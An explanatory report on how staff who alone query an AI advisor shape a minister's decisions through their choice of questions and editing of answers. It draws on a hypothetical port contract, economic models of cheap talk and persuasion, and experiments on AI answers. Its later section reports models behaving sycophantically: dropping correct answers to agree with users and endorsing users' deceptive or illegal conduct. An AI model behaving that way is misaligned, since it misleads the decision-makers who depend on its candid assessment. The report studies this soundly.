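# How the people who query an AI advisor for an institution influence its decisions

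## Why some institutions reach an AI advisor only through a few people

An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult for analysis or recommendations, rather than one that acts by itself. In some institutions the decision-maker, the person or body with formal power to decide, never consults the advisor. A few members of staff, called gatekeepers, query it for the decision-maker. They choose the questions, read the answers and report what they think matters. Gatekeepers have exclusive access when nobody else in the institution queries the advisor, whether because of technical limits, rules or habit.

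Staff stood between leaders and their sources of advice long before computers. The Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854, in effect the founding document of the British civil service, gave permanent officials the role to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers, and the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* begins from that phrase. An AI advisor can make it easier for staff to distort advice, but also easier to check what the advice was. A human expert whom an official misquotes can complain to the minister, while an AI advisor normally cannot. It will also answer a reworded question within minutes, so a gatekeeper can collect several answers and keep one. But because every answer exists as text, the institution can keep the raw output, which is the advisor's full answer before anyone selects, shortens or rewords it. A conversation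 with a human expert often leaves only somebody's notes.

### Three kinds of exclusive access

The limit on access is technical when the institution has only a few accounts or runs the system on a network that few people can reach. In October 2025, Crown Law, the New Zealand government's legal office, was testing three AI services in "contained test groups", with five licences for Microsoft's assistant Copilot (Crown Law, 2025). Staff without an account had to ask a colleague if they wanted an answer from those services.

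Legal rules may limit who can query an AI advisor. Some rules require a security clearance, since a person who may not read a file may not question an advisor about it. Others may restrict access to the AI system itself. In June 2026, the US government individually approved the roughly 20 partners to whom OpenAI first released its model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web (2026).

Habitual exclusive access is harder to see, because the decision-maker could ask the advisor but never does. In November 2026 a photographer captured an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking the chatbot ChatGPT how to make a conference speech "a little more emotive", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*. ChatGPT is open to the public, so the aide was probably typing because staff in a leader's office ordinarily do such work. The photograph cannot show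 whether Burnham also uses it himself. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 company executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that more than two thirds used AI in a typical working week, but for only 1.5 hours on average, and that one quarter did not use it at all. These figures are consistent with habitual gatekeeping but don't prove it, since executives who never use a chatbot may have staff who never use one either. Some leaders are keen users. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation based in Germany and Switzerland, recounts in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has described spending an hour or two on many days structuring his thoughts with a chatbot.

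The difference matters because it determines what would end the exclusivity. A decision-maker who goes through staff only out of habit already has a second route to an advisor, independent of the gatekeeper. A decision-maker without an account has to buy one, and one without a clearance needs somebody to change or waive a rule. Even an unused second route may alter what staff report. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a similar case, in which a human adviser's client may or may not also ask an AI. The adviser anticipates this and shifts the recommendation to counteract the AI's. A second route therefore changes a gatekeeper's incentives, but it does not necessarily make the gatekeeper more candid.

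Institutions usually have ordinary reasons for this arrangement. One is cost. Whittome (2025), in *AI software and AI tools at Crown Law*, obtained the office's figures, and a reader's note on the request puts its five Copilot licences at about 2,550 New Zealand dollars a year, or some 510 each. That price may explain why a large office does not buy a licence for everybody, but it hardly explains why the head of the office has none. Secrecy is a stronger reason. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2025) lets staff put non-public information only into Copilot, which runs inside the ministry's own secure system. Skill also matters, because answers change with the wording of the question and an untrained user may not notice. Accountability is another reason to keep the list of users short. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh), a set of guidelines that AlgorithmWatch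 issued in June 2026, recommends one named owner for each piece of work in which a chatbot might influence a decision, and a second person to check it. Finally, ministers and chief executives have little time, and they employ staff to do work such as reading long answers.

### One question, two honest briefs

In a hypothetical case, a ministry must advise its minister on whether to approve a contract for a foreign company to enlarge the country's main container port and run it for 25 years. The file holds confidential bids and a note from the security service, so the ministry keeps its AI advisor on a closed network, and only three analysts have both the clearance and an account. The minister has asked them only whether to approve the contract, and wants a one-page answer by Friday.

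A gatekeeper can change what the minister hears at six points between that question and the page on the minister's desk. At some of them the gatekeeper influences the minister by framing, which means choosing and wording the question, supplying context, and presenting the answer. At others the gatekeeper does so by filtering, which means choosing which answers, or parts of them, reach the decision-maker.

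| Point | What the gatekeeper settles | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | What to ask, and in which words | Framing |
| Context supplied | Which documents and background go in with the question | Framing |
| Choice of model | Which AI system gets the question | Framing; filtering if the gatekeeper asks several systems and reports one |
| Repetition and choice among answers | How often to ask, and which answer to keep | Filtering |
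| Shortening and rewording | What to cut, and how to phrase the rest | Filtering in the cuts, framing in the new wording |
| Statement of the source | Whose judgment the brief presents | Framing |

The job might go to an analyst called Silva or to her colleague Brandt. The file, the advisor and the minister would be the same either way.

Silva and Brandt each have to make the minister's question more specific before asking the advisor, because "should" leaves open what the minister wants from a port. Silva asks whether the contract's benefits to the country exceed its costs over 25 years. Brandt asks what could go wrong for the country under the contract, and how easily a later government could undo it. Both are fair readings of the minister's question. Helming and Marsh imagine a similar case in which an official asks a chatbot for the best approach to traffic congestion, and it recommends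 road pricing as the most efficient. When the official then asks for an approach that limits costs for low-income commuters, the chatbot recommends more public transport. Helming and Marsh regard both answers as factually defensible, though they lead to different policies.

The question a gatekeeper asks tends to determine the context they attach. Silva attaches the bids, a forecast of trade and the finance ministry's estimates. Brandt attaches the bids, the security service's note on the company's owners, and court papers from a dispute at another port that the company runs. Background about the reader is also context. In small tests, AlgorithmWatch had a language model answer emails from the offices of two German politicians, which both asked what the evidence on AI regulation "most strongly supports". The model judged strong regulation better supported when answering the office of Saskia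 Esken, of the centre-left, and caution about regulation better supported when answering the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right, both with medium confidence. The emails also differed in the worries they expressed, so the names alone may not have caused the reversal, and similar changes in other tests had no such effect. Still, a gatekeeper can change the advisor's assessment of the evidence by adding a line of background that seems merely polite, such as the minister's known views on foreign investment.

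The closed network offers two models. Silva chooses the one the ministry bought for financial work, and Brandt chooses a newer general one. In real offices, a secrecy rule can limit what context a user may give each model. An analyst at the Ministry for Regulation who prefers ChatGPT to Copilot may use it, but can't include the internal file.

Silva and Brandt both know that a model can give different answers to the same question, so each asks five times. Silva gets four answers for approval and one that advises waiting until the company accepts a break clause, which would let the government end the contract early. Brandt gets three answers against approval and two in favour of it on condition of a break clause. Reporting the majority view is a sensible rule, and each of them follows it, but in both cases it leaves out the break clause, the one option that might have satisfied everybody.

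Each analyst keeps an eleven-page answer. Silva has one line for figures, so she gives the central estimate, a net gain of 400 million, and leaves out the range, from a loss of 100 million to a gain of 900 million. Brandt includes the finding that a later government could recover the port only by paying heavy compensation. He cuts the advisor's estimate of about a one in ten chance of a serious dispute because he thinks it is guesswork.

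Silva and Brandt also state the source differently. Silva labels her page at the top as the AI advisor's analysis, checked by staff. Brandt presents his as the ministry's assessment and mentions the AI advisor in a footnote. Practice varies even within one government. The Ministry for Regulation tells staff to identify AI-generated text in a footnote in formal documents, while the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) replied to an information request that its templates for formal briefings had no box for disclosing generative AI use.

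Silva's page comes down to this:

> The contract should bring the country a net gain of about 400 million over 25 years. Recommendation: approve.

And Brandt's to this:

> The contract would place our main port for 25 years with owners the security service has concerns about. Taking it back would be very expensive. The recommendation is to refuse the contract.

The minister approves the contract if Silva writes the page and refuses it if Brandt does. Neither analyst writes anything false or sets out to get a particular result. The minister has the formal right to decide, but the outcome depends on which analyst happens to take the job. Economists call this kind of power real authority, meaning effective control over a decision that comes from being better informed than the person with the formal right to make it. The example was designed to produce opposite decisions. Both analysts would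 probably have recommended refusing a plainly bad contract, and we would need evidence to know how often real decisions are this finely balanced.

### Distortion, error and useful editing

A gatekeeper who changes what the decision-maker hears may be doing one of several different things. Deliberate distortion means altering the report to produce a conclusion that the gatekeeper knows a fair account would not support. Brandt would have done this if he had kept asking until he got enough refusals and then left out the earlier answers. Substitution means passing on one's own judgment where the recipient expects the advisor's. Silva would be substituting if she slipped her own opinion of the company's managers in under a heading that credits the AI advisor. Substitution can be a form of deliberate distortion, but people also do it innocently when they have worked on a text for days and no longer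 remember which thoughts were theirs.

Honest errors include misreading a figure, dropping a "not", and asking a leading question without realising it. The Ministry for Regulation warns its staff that AI systems can be "biased and gullible when responding to leading questions".

Institutions have gatekeepers because an advisor's answers need editing. Somebody has to cut eleven pages to one, remove a court case that the model invented, and add facts the advisor could not have had, such as the finance minister's earlier threat to resign over the port. Research on organisations has long treated gatekeepers as potentially valuable for similar reasons. In *The Influence of Gatekeepers on Project Performance in a Major R&D Facility*, Katz and Tushman (1980) compared project groups with and without gatekeepers, and described gatekeepers as a possible link between an organisation and outside knowledge.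 Those gatekeepers were laboratory researchers whose colleagues could also get outside knowledge directly, so the finding applies only partly to staff who have exclusive access to an advisor.

The minister cannot tell from the page alone whether an analyst has distorted the advisor's answer, made an error or simply edited it. The raw output would reveal the missing range and the missing one in ten. To find the break clause, the minister would need a query log of every question put to the advisor and every answer, including those nobody used. Neither record would establish motive, since a discarded answer looks the same whether the analyst thought it poor or merely unwelcome. In the port case, neither analyst committed misconduct. Both made edits they considered useful, so a ministry that looked only for dishonest or careless staff would approve both pages, even though the decision depended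 on which analyst was on duty.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models can show when a gatekeeper with given interests would slant a report and when the decision-maker should listen anyway, but not how common those interests are. Experiments on AI systems can isolate the effect of changing a single word or document. They cover the first points in the table well, but not what happens when someone in an office then writes a brief. Experiments on how people pass on advice cover the later points, mostly with human advice. Historical cases from intelligence services and leaders' offices show what happens over years, with real stakes and careers, but there too the advice came from people rather than an AI.

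Surveys can suggest how many managers get computer output through staff, but only as far as managers notice and admit it. Fieldwork gives the closest view of this arrangement, but it covers few sites and mostly older systems. At the Dutch police, for example, intelligence officers interpreted a crime-predicting algorithm for managers. Documented cases of officials using chatbots involve the relevant technology and real decisions, but they tend to become public because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Access rules specify who may query the advisor, but not what those people then report.

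Few studies directly trace the whole chain from a gatekeeper's question to a decision-maker's choice, partly because outsiders rarely see the questions. A British information request produced the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, but AlgorithmWatch counts only seven, and the government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious". When AlgorithmWatch asked for the German digital minister's prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

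## Formal models of an intermediary's influence

Economists can study how staff influence decisions without seeing any prompts. They assume what each person wants and knows, then work out what someone who reasons correctly would report or decide. The models below were not designed for AI advisors. Most also assume a gatekeeper who wants a particular outcome, which neither Silva nor Brandt did in the port case. The calculations here assume that both analysts do.

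### Why the better-informed person decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how real authority arises. A principal, here the minister, may choose one of several projects or none. An agent, here the analyst, investigates them. Each learns all the payoffs with a probability that rises with effort, and otherwise learns nothing. A minister who learns the payoffs picks the project she likes best. If only the analyst learns them, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, which Aghion and Tirole call rubber-stamping. She could overrule him but has no reason to, because his favourite is good for her on average and picking another project blindly would risk a very bad one.

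If the minister is informed with probability E and the analyst with probability e, the analyst has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. For example, if the minister is informed on one file in five and the analyst on four in five, the analyst decides 64% of the time. When he does, the minister gets a fraction α of the benefit her own preferred option would have given her. Aghion and Tirole call α congruence, and it measures how far the analyst's preferred option also suits the minister.

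The analyst loses this power whenever the minister informs herself. He also loses it if the option he prefers would harm her on average, since she would then do better to refuse everything. In a variant where one option would certainly harm her and the analyst can prove what he knows, she can withhold her signature until he rules that option out. Several superiors with different aims may check him more closely, although he may be able to play them off against each other.

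An intermediary has more influence when the minister is overloaded or rushed. A minister with many subordinates studies each file less, and one with a deadline stops investigating sooner. Aghion and Tirole point out that an agent who prefers a different option from the principal might want to delay a proposal to leave less time for checking, but that the delay could arouse suspicion. The port minister wanted her page by Friday, so she was likely to accept whatever it recommended.

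When the minister checks more closely, the analyst works less hard because he expects to be overruled. He may also withhold background information that would help her investigate. In the model, he shares it only if β exceeds e, where β is the fraction of his own benefit that he gets from her favourite project. An analyst who is confident of finding the answer himself therefore has less reason to help the minister find it.

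The model does not measure how much real authority staff have. Counting how often ministers overrule their staff would be misleading, as Aghion and Tirole note, because subordinates do not propose what they expect will be rejected.

### Reports that nobody can check

A gatekeeper who paraphrases an AI advisor's answer is engaging in what economists call cheap talk, which is sending a message that is free to send and that the recipient cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* how much information such a message can carry when the sender and recipient want somewhat different things.

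Suppose the minister must decide how large a guarantee deposit the port company should pay. The AI advisor's answer, which only Brandt sees, gives the best amount for the ministry, and every amount from 0 to 100 million is equally likely. Brandt always wants 5 million more than the best amount, and the minister knows this. Each of them suffers a loss equal to the square of the difference between the actual deposit and the one they want. When the amounts are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Brandt's bias b is 1/20.

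Brandt can't simply report the figure. If the minister believed him, he would add 5 million, so she would subtract 5 million, so he would add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several intervals contains the true figure. At each boundary between intervals, Brandt must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, derives the rule that the boundaries must then follow:

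a(n+1) = 2a(n) − a(n−1) + 4b

Each interval is therefore wider than the previous one by 4b. Starting from zero, the nth boundary lies at n·a(1) + 2n(n−1)b, and the last of N boundaries must equal 1. The first interval has a positive width only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this condition is the number of messages the minister can usefully distinguish.

With b = 1/20, the expression equals 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4, so Brandt can send three messages. He can report that the deposit should be low, medium or high, with boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467, and the minister asks for the midpoint of that interval, which is about 7, 30 or 73 million. With b = 1/4, the expression equals 1 for N = 2, but it must be less than 1 for Brandt to have two messages. His report then conveys nothing, and the minister asks for 50 million whatever he writes.

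In both cases the average deposit is 50 million, the same as if the minister had read the advisor's answer herself. Brandt's bias makes her decisions less accurate without raising the average. The typical error (the root mean square) is 12.6 million when he has three messages and 28.9 million when he has none, and Brandt suffers from this inaccuracy as much as she does. If a minister knows her gatekeeper's bias and allows for it correctly, she loses information, but the gatekeeper cannot push her decisions in his direction on average.

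### Adding another link to the chain

A brief often passes through several people, and the original source may have a slant too. In *Hierarchical cheap talk* (2013), Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada studied chains in which everybody wants to influence the final decision. As long as nobody randomises, the chain cannot transmit more than the source could have told the decision-maker directly, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference. Their *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) shows that any outcome possible with a more biased intermediary is also possible with a less biased one. A ministry therefore cannot gain information by making one person in such a chain more partisan, and may lose some.

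An intermediary that handles messages unpredictably can improve communication. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) recount Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two possible situations. The recipient knows the situation if the pigeon arrives, but otherwise cannot tell whether it got lost or never left. This doubt makes the sender willing to use the pigeon honestly. The two could not have communicated at all with a reliable pigeon. Blume and colleagues found that a small amount of noise can help at almost every level of bias in Crawford and Sobel's uniform case.

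A self-interested mediator can supply the noise. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved that for any bias of the expert, some self-interested mediator with the opposite bias serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one would. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction as the expert*, showed that a mediator with a stronger bias in the same direction can also help. In their model, the expert sees a number from 0 to 3 and wants a decision somewhat above it. If the expert wants 0.6 more, a mediator can help by passing reports on unchanged nine times in ten and otherwise raising them one step. An expert who sees 0 then no longer claims to have seen 1, because the mediator might raise that claim far too high. The decision-maker's average squared error falls from 0.5 to about 0.2.

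*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* applies the idea to a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. In its model, a senior official with the opposite bias can improve matters by filtering what the junior reports. In Migrow's *Designing Communication Hierarchies to Elicit Information*, the manager designs the whole communication network. Under simple conditions, the best design has a single intermediary who talks to the manager directly.

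These benefits arise because the source anticipates the intermediary and changes its report accordingly. A junior official will do that, but an AI advisor usually doesn't know who will edit its answer, so the prospect of editing cannot make its answer more accurate. The findings therefore support having a senior official read an analyst's brief more than they support placing an analyst between the minister and the AI advisor.

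### Choosing the inquiry

Gatekeepers choose the question as well as the wording of the report. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) isolates the effect of choosing the question by letting one person design an investigation while requiring an honest report of its result. The paper's example is a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers fit a ministry that reviews contracts. Suppose that 30% of contracts are sound, and that the minister approves a contract only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. Silva, who queries the ministry's AI advisor, wants as many approvals as possible. If nobody investigates, the minister refuses every contract. If Silva has the advisor establish whether each contract is sound, the minister approves 30%.

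Silva can get more contracts approved with a review that passes every sound contract and three in seven of the unsound ones. Out of 100 contracts, all 30 sound ones pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A contract that passes is therefore exactly 50% likely to be sound, and the minister approves all 60. Approvals have doubled from 30% to 60%, even though Silva has reported every result truthfully and the minister knows how lenient the review is.

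The minister gains nothing from this review. With it, she makes 70 correct decisions (30 approvals and 40 refusals). She would also have made 70 correct decisions by refusing every contract, since 70 were unsound.

Silva can do this because correct reasoning requires only that the minister's beliefs average out to the original 30%, as they do with sixty contracts at 50% and forty at zero. Silva loses nothing by making the forty look hopeless, since the minister would have refused them anyway. In a yes-or-no decision like this, the approval rate can be at most the initial share of sound contracts divided by the confidence the minister requires. A minister who required 75% confidence would approve at most 40%. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* extends the model to a sender who must get a case past several people, and finds that one optimal strategy is to target the person who is hardest to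 persuade. So a demanding senior official could protect a lenient minister.

A gatekeeper could make such a review lenient just by choosing the question. If the gatekeeper asks the AI advisor whether a contract meets normal commercial terms, the review might pass nearly every sound contract and many unsound ones. Asking the advisor to find the clause most likely to cause a loss would catch more of the unsound ones.

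The model assumes what economists call commitment, which means that the minister knows which inquiry Silva ran and Silva cannot hide or alter the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of medical trials, which researchers must register before they enrol anyone. They also show that their conclusions still hold if the sender can withhold results, provided that whatever she does report is verifiable and the recipient knows which inquiry she chose. Few gatekeepers work under these conditions, since the minister rarely sees the question and an analyst who dislikes an answer can ask again. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender without commitment cannot gain more than one with it. The 60% is therefore an upper limit, as long as the minister reasons correctly and understands how her information reaches her.

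*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines commitment that holds only some of the time. The reader receives either the official report or whatever message the sender prefers, and cannot tell which. Suppose Silva can sometimes replace a review's result with a pass. If she can do this in at most three reviews in seven, she can still get 60 approvals by making the official review stricter. Above that rate, a pass is such weak evidence that the minister approves nothing.

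Effort also affects what a gatekeeper asks. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender must make an effort to get information, and found that she learns only what she will pass on. Her influence lies in what she never asks, so a search of her records would find no suppressed answers. Deimen and Szalay (2017) compared an expert who advises with one who decides. The expert who decides investigates what matters to him. In some of their cases, the expert who only advises gathers information that is equally useful to both sides, because the decision-maker would discount information that favored the expert's interests. The decision-maker then does better to keep the decision. An AI advisor reduces the effort each question takes, so a gatekeeper may collect answers she will never use. But somebody still has to read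 and check them, so Pei's finding may still hold in part.

### What silence gives away

Some gatekeepers can attach or omit the raw output but cannot forge it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981. Suppose the AI advisor scores a contract between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and Silva wants the minister to think well of the contract. The minister knows that Silva has a score.

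If Silva shows nothing, the minister might begin by assuming an average score of 0.5. Silva would then show every score above 0.5, so silence would mean a score below that, with an average of 0.25. But then she would also show every score above 0.25, and the same reasoning repeats until she hides only the worst possible score, so the minister can take silence to mean that score.

The argument fails if the minister isn't sure that a score exists. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye modelled this situation in 1985. Let p be the probability that Silva has a score. She shows scores above some threshold t and hides the rest. When the minister hears nothing, either there is no score, in which case the expected quality is 0.5, or Silva is hiding one that averages t/2. At the threshold, showing the score must leave the same impression as silence:

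t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

This simplifies to pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, which gives the following results.

| Probability that Silva has a score (p) | Share of scores she hides | Chance that a silence conceals a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% |

The minister's suspicion hurts honest analysts. At p = 0.9, the minister values the contract at 0.24 instead of 0.5 even when the analyst really has no score.

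In the port case the minister knew that her staff were using an AI advisor, so both analysts had to send her something, and each left things out of the page they sent. Forecasts usually come with a range, so an alert minister might have guessed from Silva's single figure that the range was uncomfortable. But neither page gave her any reason to suspect that the advisor had proposed a break clause. Gatekeepers can leave out an answer with the least risk of being noticed when the minister doesn't know that anyone asked the question, and repeated querying gives them more such answers.

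### Rival gatekeepers

A minister with two analysts can compare their reports. Wolitzky shows that, in theory, it is an equilibrium for both analysts to tell the whole truth if they see the same answer and the minister can respond to any disagreement with a decision that both dislike. The supplementary appendix by Ambrus and colleagues gives a numerical example on a scale from 0 to 1. A source with a bias of 0.1 that talks directly to the decision-maker could distinguish low cases from high ones, leading to decisions of 0.15 and 0.65. An intermediary with a bias of 0.8 would prevent this by always reporting the high case. Two such intermediaries working in parallel make the distinction possible again, because the decision-maker can treat conflicting reports as evidence that the true value is 0 and decide accordingly, which both would dislike.

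That solution works only if disagreement is a sure sign of dishonesty. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) considers only equilibria that survive small errors in what the advisers observe, and finds that full honesty is then impossible. The decision-maker does best with advisers whose biases are small and point in opposite directions. Lu's model is closer to the port case, where two honest analysts reached opposite conclusions from the same file, and a minister who punished every disagreement would have punished them both.

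In separate work on experts with imperfect information, Ambrus identifies conditions in which a decision-maker does strictly better by consulting several experts than by handing the decision to one. But those experts have their own information, whereas two analysts who query the same AI advisor will share its mistakes, and comparing what they write would not expose those mistakes.

### When the minister misjudges the gatekeeper

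Little's (2023) overview of formal work on persuasion is limited to recipients who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs correctly. Most of the results above require both of these strong assumptions. A minister may not know what her analyst wants, or may know but fail to allow for it.

Suppose the minister wrongly thinks Brandt is neutral and accepts his figures for the deposit. He adds 5 million every time, so the average deposit rises from 50 to 55 million. Brandt can now steer her, which he could not do when she knew his bias. Yet her typical error is only 5 million, less than half the 12.6 million when she knew his bias and allowed for it. Even if he added 25 million, her error would be smaller than the 28.9 million that would result from ignoring him. Believing Brandt amounts to letting him decide, and *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* cites a well-known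 result by Dessein that delegation beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk could convey any information. The same paper finds that, for some differences in preferences, hearing the junior official through a suitable senior one is better still. A minister can therefore make larger errors by distrusting a mildly biased gatekeeper than by trusting him.

Uncertainty about bias does not always reduce communication. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the recipient doesn't know the sender's bias, but senders who share the recipient's aims can still report low values exactly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites evidence that many people dislike lying. Gatekeepers who dislike lying would convey more than cheap talk models predict, but they may still leave things out.

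Silva's 60% ceiling also holds only if the minister knows how the review was conducted. If the minister took every pass as good evidence without knowing how lenient the review was, Silva could pass all 100 contracts and get 100 approvals.

Silva might also misjudge the minister. Her review raises the minister's confidence in each approved contract exactly to the threshold she assumes, so if the minister requires 55% confidence, she gets no approvals at all. Robertson gives the judge in the original example a stronger dislike of convicting the innocent, which makes persuasion less effective, and shows that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how strong that dislike is. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge knows how many defendants are guilty, but the inexperienced prosecutor doesn't. A gatekeeper with such doubts would leave a margin. If Silva designs the review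 for a minister who requires 60% confidence, she gets 50 approvals instead of 60. New staff are therefore likely to have less of this power than those who have served the same minister for years.

### Whether a stronger advisor strengthens the gatekeeper

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the effect of a stronger AI advisor depends on who can use it. Suppose the minister and the analyst have equal stakes, and each gets 70% of their full benefit from the other's favourite project. Becoming informed with probability x takes either of them x² in effort, which a good advisor cuts to 0.55x². The model gives these results for three cases. The minister's payoff is net of her effort and is shown as a share of what her favourite project is worth.

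| Who can use the advisor | Analyst informed | Minister informed | Analyst decides | Minister's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 39% | 18% | 0.37 |
| Analyst only | 67% | 27% | 49% | 0.54 |
| Both | 20% | 78% | 4% | 0.48 |

Exclusive access more than doubles the analyst's real authority, and the minister is still better off than with no advisor. When the minister gets access too, she regains control, but the analyst makes little effort and the minister's payoff falls slightly. That fall depends on the numbers chosen here. Aghion and Tirole say only that a change in how hard it is for the principal to investigate could help or hurt her.

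A more precise advisor can leave the minister worse informed. Suppose the advisor could place the best deposit only within bands of 20 million. Brandt, who wants 5 million extra, would report the band honestly, because claiming the next band up would raise the deposit by 20 million, more than Brandt wants. The minister's typical error would be about 5.8 million. If the advisor gives an exact figure, Brandt can exaggerate by small amounts, so the minister stops believing exact figures and her error rises to 12.6 million. Wolitzky makes the general point with a grid of possible values, where full honesty breaks down once the grid is fine enough. The problem disappears if the minister can read the raw output.

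Under the disclosure model, a capable advisor weakens the gatekeeper if the advisor's reliability is well known. If the minister is 99% sure that an answer exists, Silva can hide only the worst 9% of answers.

When Silva designs the inquiry, a stronger advisor helps her only up to a point. An advisor that can't tell sound contracts from unsound ones gives her no way to win approvals. One that passes every sound contract and catches 40 of the 70 unsound ones already gets her the maximum of 60 approvals. Silva would have no reason to ask a perfect advisor to catch all 70.

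## Experiments on how the asker changes an AI's answer

Silva could double her approvals only because a different question would get a different verdict from the AI advisor. Researchers have tested whether real models behave this way by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing only what an asker controls: the model, the wording, the context, or the number of attempts. In most of these tests, a person or a script asks the question and the researchers score the answer, so the tests don't include the step of writing a brief for a minister.

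### Which model gets the question

*How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes a test of eight AI models on one workplace dilemma. A colleague in a responsible job shows signs of impairment, and the model must recommend either handling the matter informally or reporting it through official channels. The researchers set the dilemma in fields such as healthcare, aviation, finance and construction, and varied the risk, the evidence and any duty to report.

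The models gave different advice. ChatGPT treated a formal report as routine procedure. Gemini moved quickly towards formal intervention as the risk rose, while DeepSeek wrote mostly about liability. Mistral never recommended a formal report, even where patients or air passengers might have been in danger. The risk of physical harm was the strongest factor leading models to recommend reporting. At a given level of risk, adding an explicit duty to report made no material difference, so a gatekeeper who attaches the staff rules might not change the advice.

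When the researchers switched Mistral to its thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, it advised immediate reporting instead of informal handling in a high-stakes aviation case. A gatekeeper can therefore reverse a recommendation by changing a setting, and someone reading a brief that named only the model would not know. INSEAD Knowledge gives no rates or sample sizes, so we know that models can disagree on such a question but not how often a manager would notice a disagreement.

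On business strategy, models may disagree much less. In *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Rogelberg (2026) reports on a study led by Esade, a Barcelona business school. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, choices such as whether a firm should put long-term or short-term growth first. Over 15,000 simulations, the models usually clustered around the same fashionable option. They often kept this preference when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons.

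The two results are compatible. Developers probably make different choices about how much risk justifies a formal report, while the Esade researchers trace the strategic fashions to training text, much of which the models are likely to share. A gatekeeper would find it hard to steer the advisor on such questions of strategy, but could easily mistake agreement among several models for confirmation. Helming and Marsh warn staff about this, and advise them to treat similar answers as "shared influence" when several colleagues have each consulted a chatbot.

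### Wording and context

Language models tend to agree with the person asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured it on factual questions, where agreeing with a wrong opinion is clearly a mistake. They put about 42,000 questions to 14 models that anyone can download. They asked each question alone, then with a correct or an incorrect opinion attached, and phrased the opinions in 21 ways.

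Introducing a wrong answer with "We think" reduced accuracy the most, from an average of 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert had the second-largest effect, reducing accuracy by 16 points. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be an expert or mentioned that the model's response would be evaluated. Seo and colleagues caution that "we" may prompt a model to continue a scenario rather than assess a claim, so the effect of that wording is the hardest to interpret.

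A user's opinion could also improve the answer. Averaged over topics, the models abandoned about 20% of their correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one, but they corrected about 53% of their wrong answers when the user suggested the right one. A well-informed gatekeeper who includes her own view may therefore get a more accurate answer, but that answer is no longer independent of her. A minister who reads that the analyst and the AI advisor both favour approval may count them as two independent opinions, although they amount to little more than one.

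*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested choices with two defensible options, which are closer to the decisions ministers face than trivia questions are. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to picking a job, and allowed only yes or no as answers. Many recent models resisted an obviously leading question. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 percentage points less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral "Is Luna the better choice?" But when the question ended in "maybe?", it agreed 14 points more often than with the neutral version.

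A plain statement of preference had a larger and more uniform effect. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that most resisted "right?". Parikh concludes that the resistance depends on how the user words the preference. So an analyst can't rely on a new model to discount a hint. If she mentions that the ministry has more or less decided to approve the contract, she has probably made approval more likely, although Parikh tested only single users describing their own choices.

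The same tendency appears when people ask about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegality. An official who asks whether her own ministry ran a tender fairly is likely to get a favorable answer.

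Giving a model a role can reverse its recommendation. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) describes a case in which a model read the same eight passages about a company under different roles. As an investor who buys and holds shares, it recommended buying and emphasised $15.4 billion in available funds. As a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, it recommended selling and emphasised a possible tax liability of $5.6 billion. When the role also guided the search for passages, it changed which ones the model received. The passage about available funds ranked second for the investor but ninth for the short seller, and the model received only the top eight. This is nearly the difference between Silva and Brandt, and it took only a line or two of instructions. One company is too few to show how common such reversals are.

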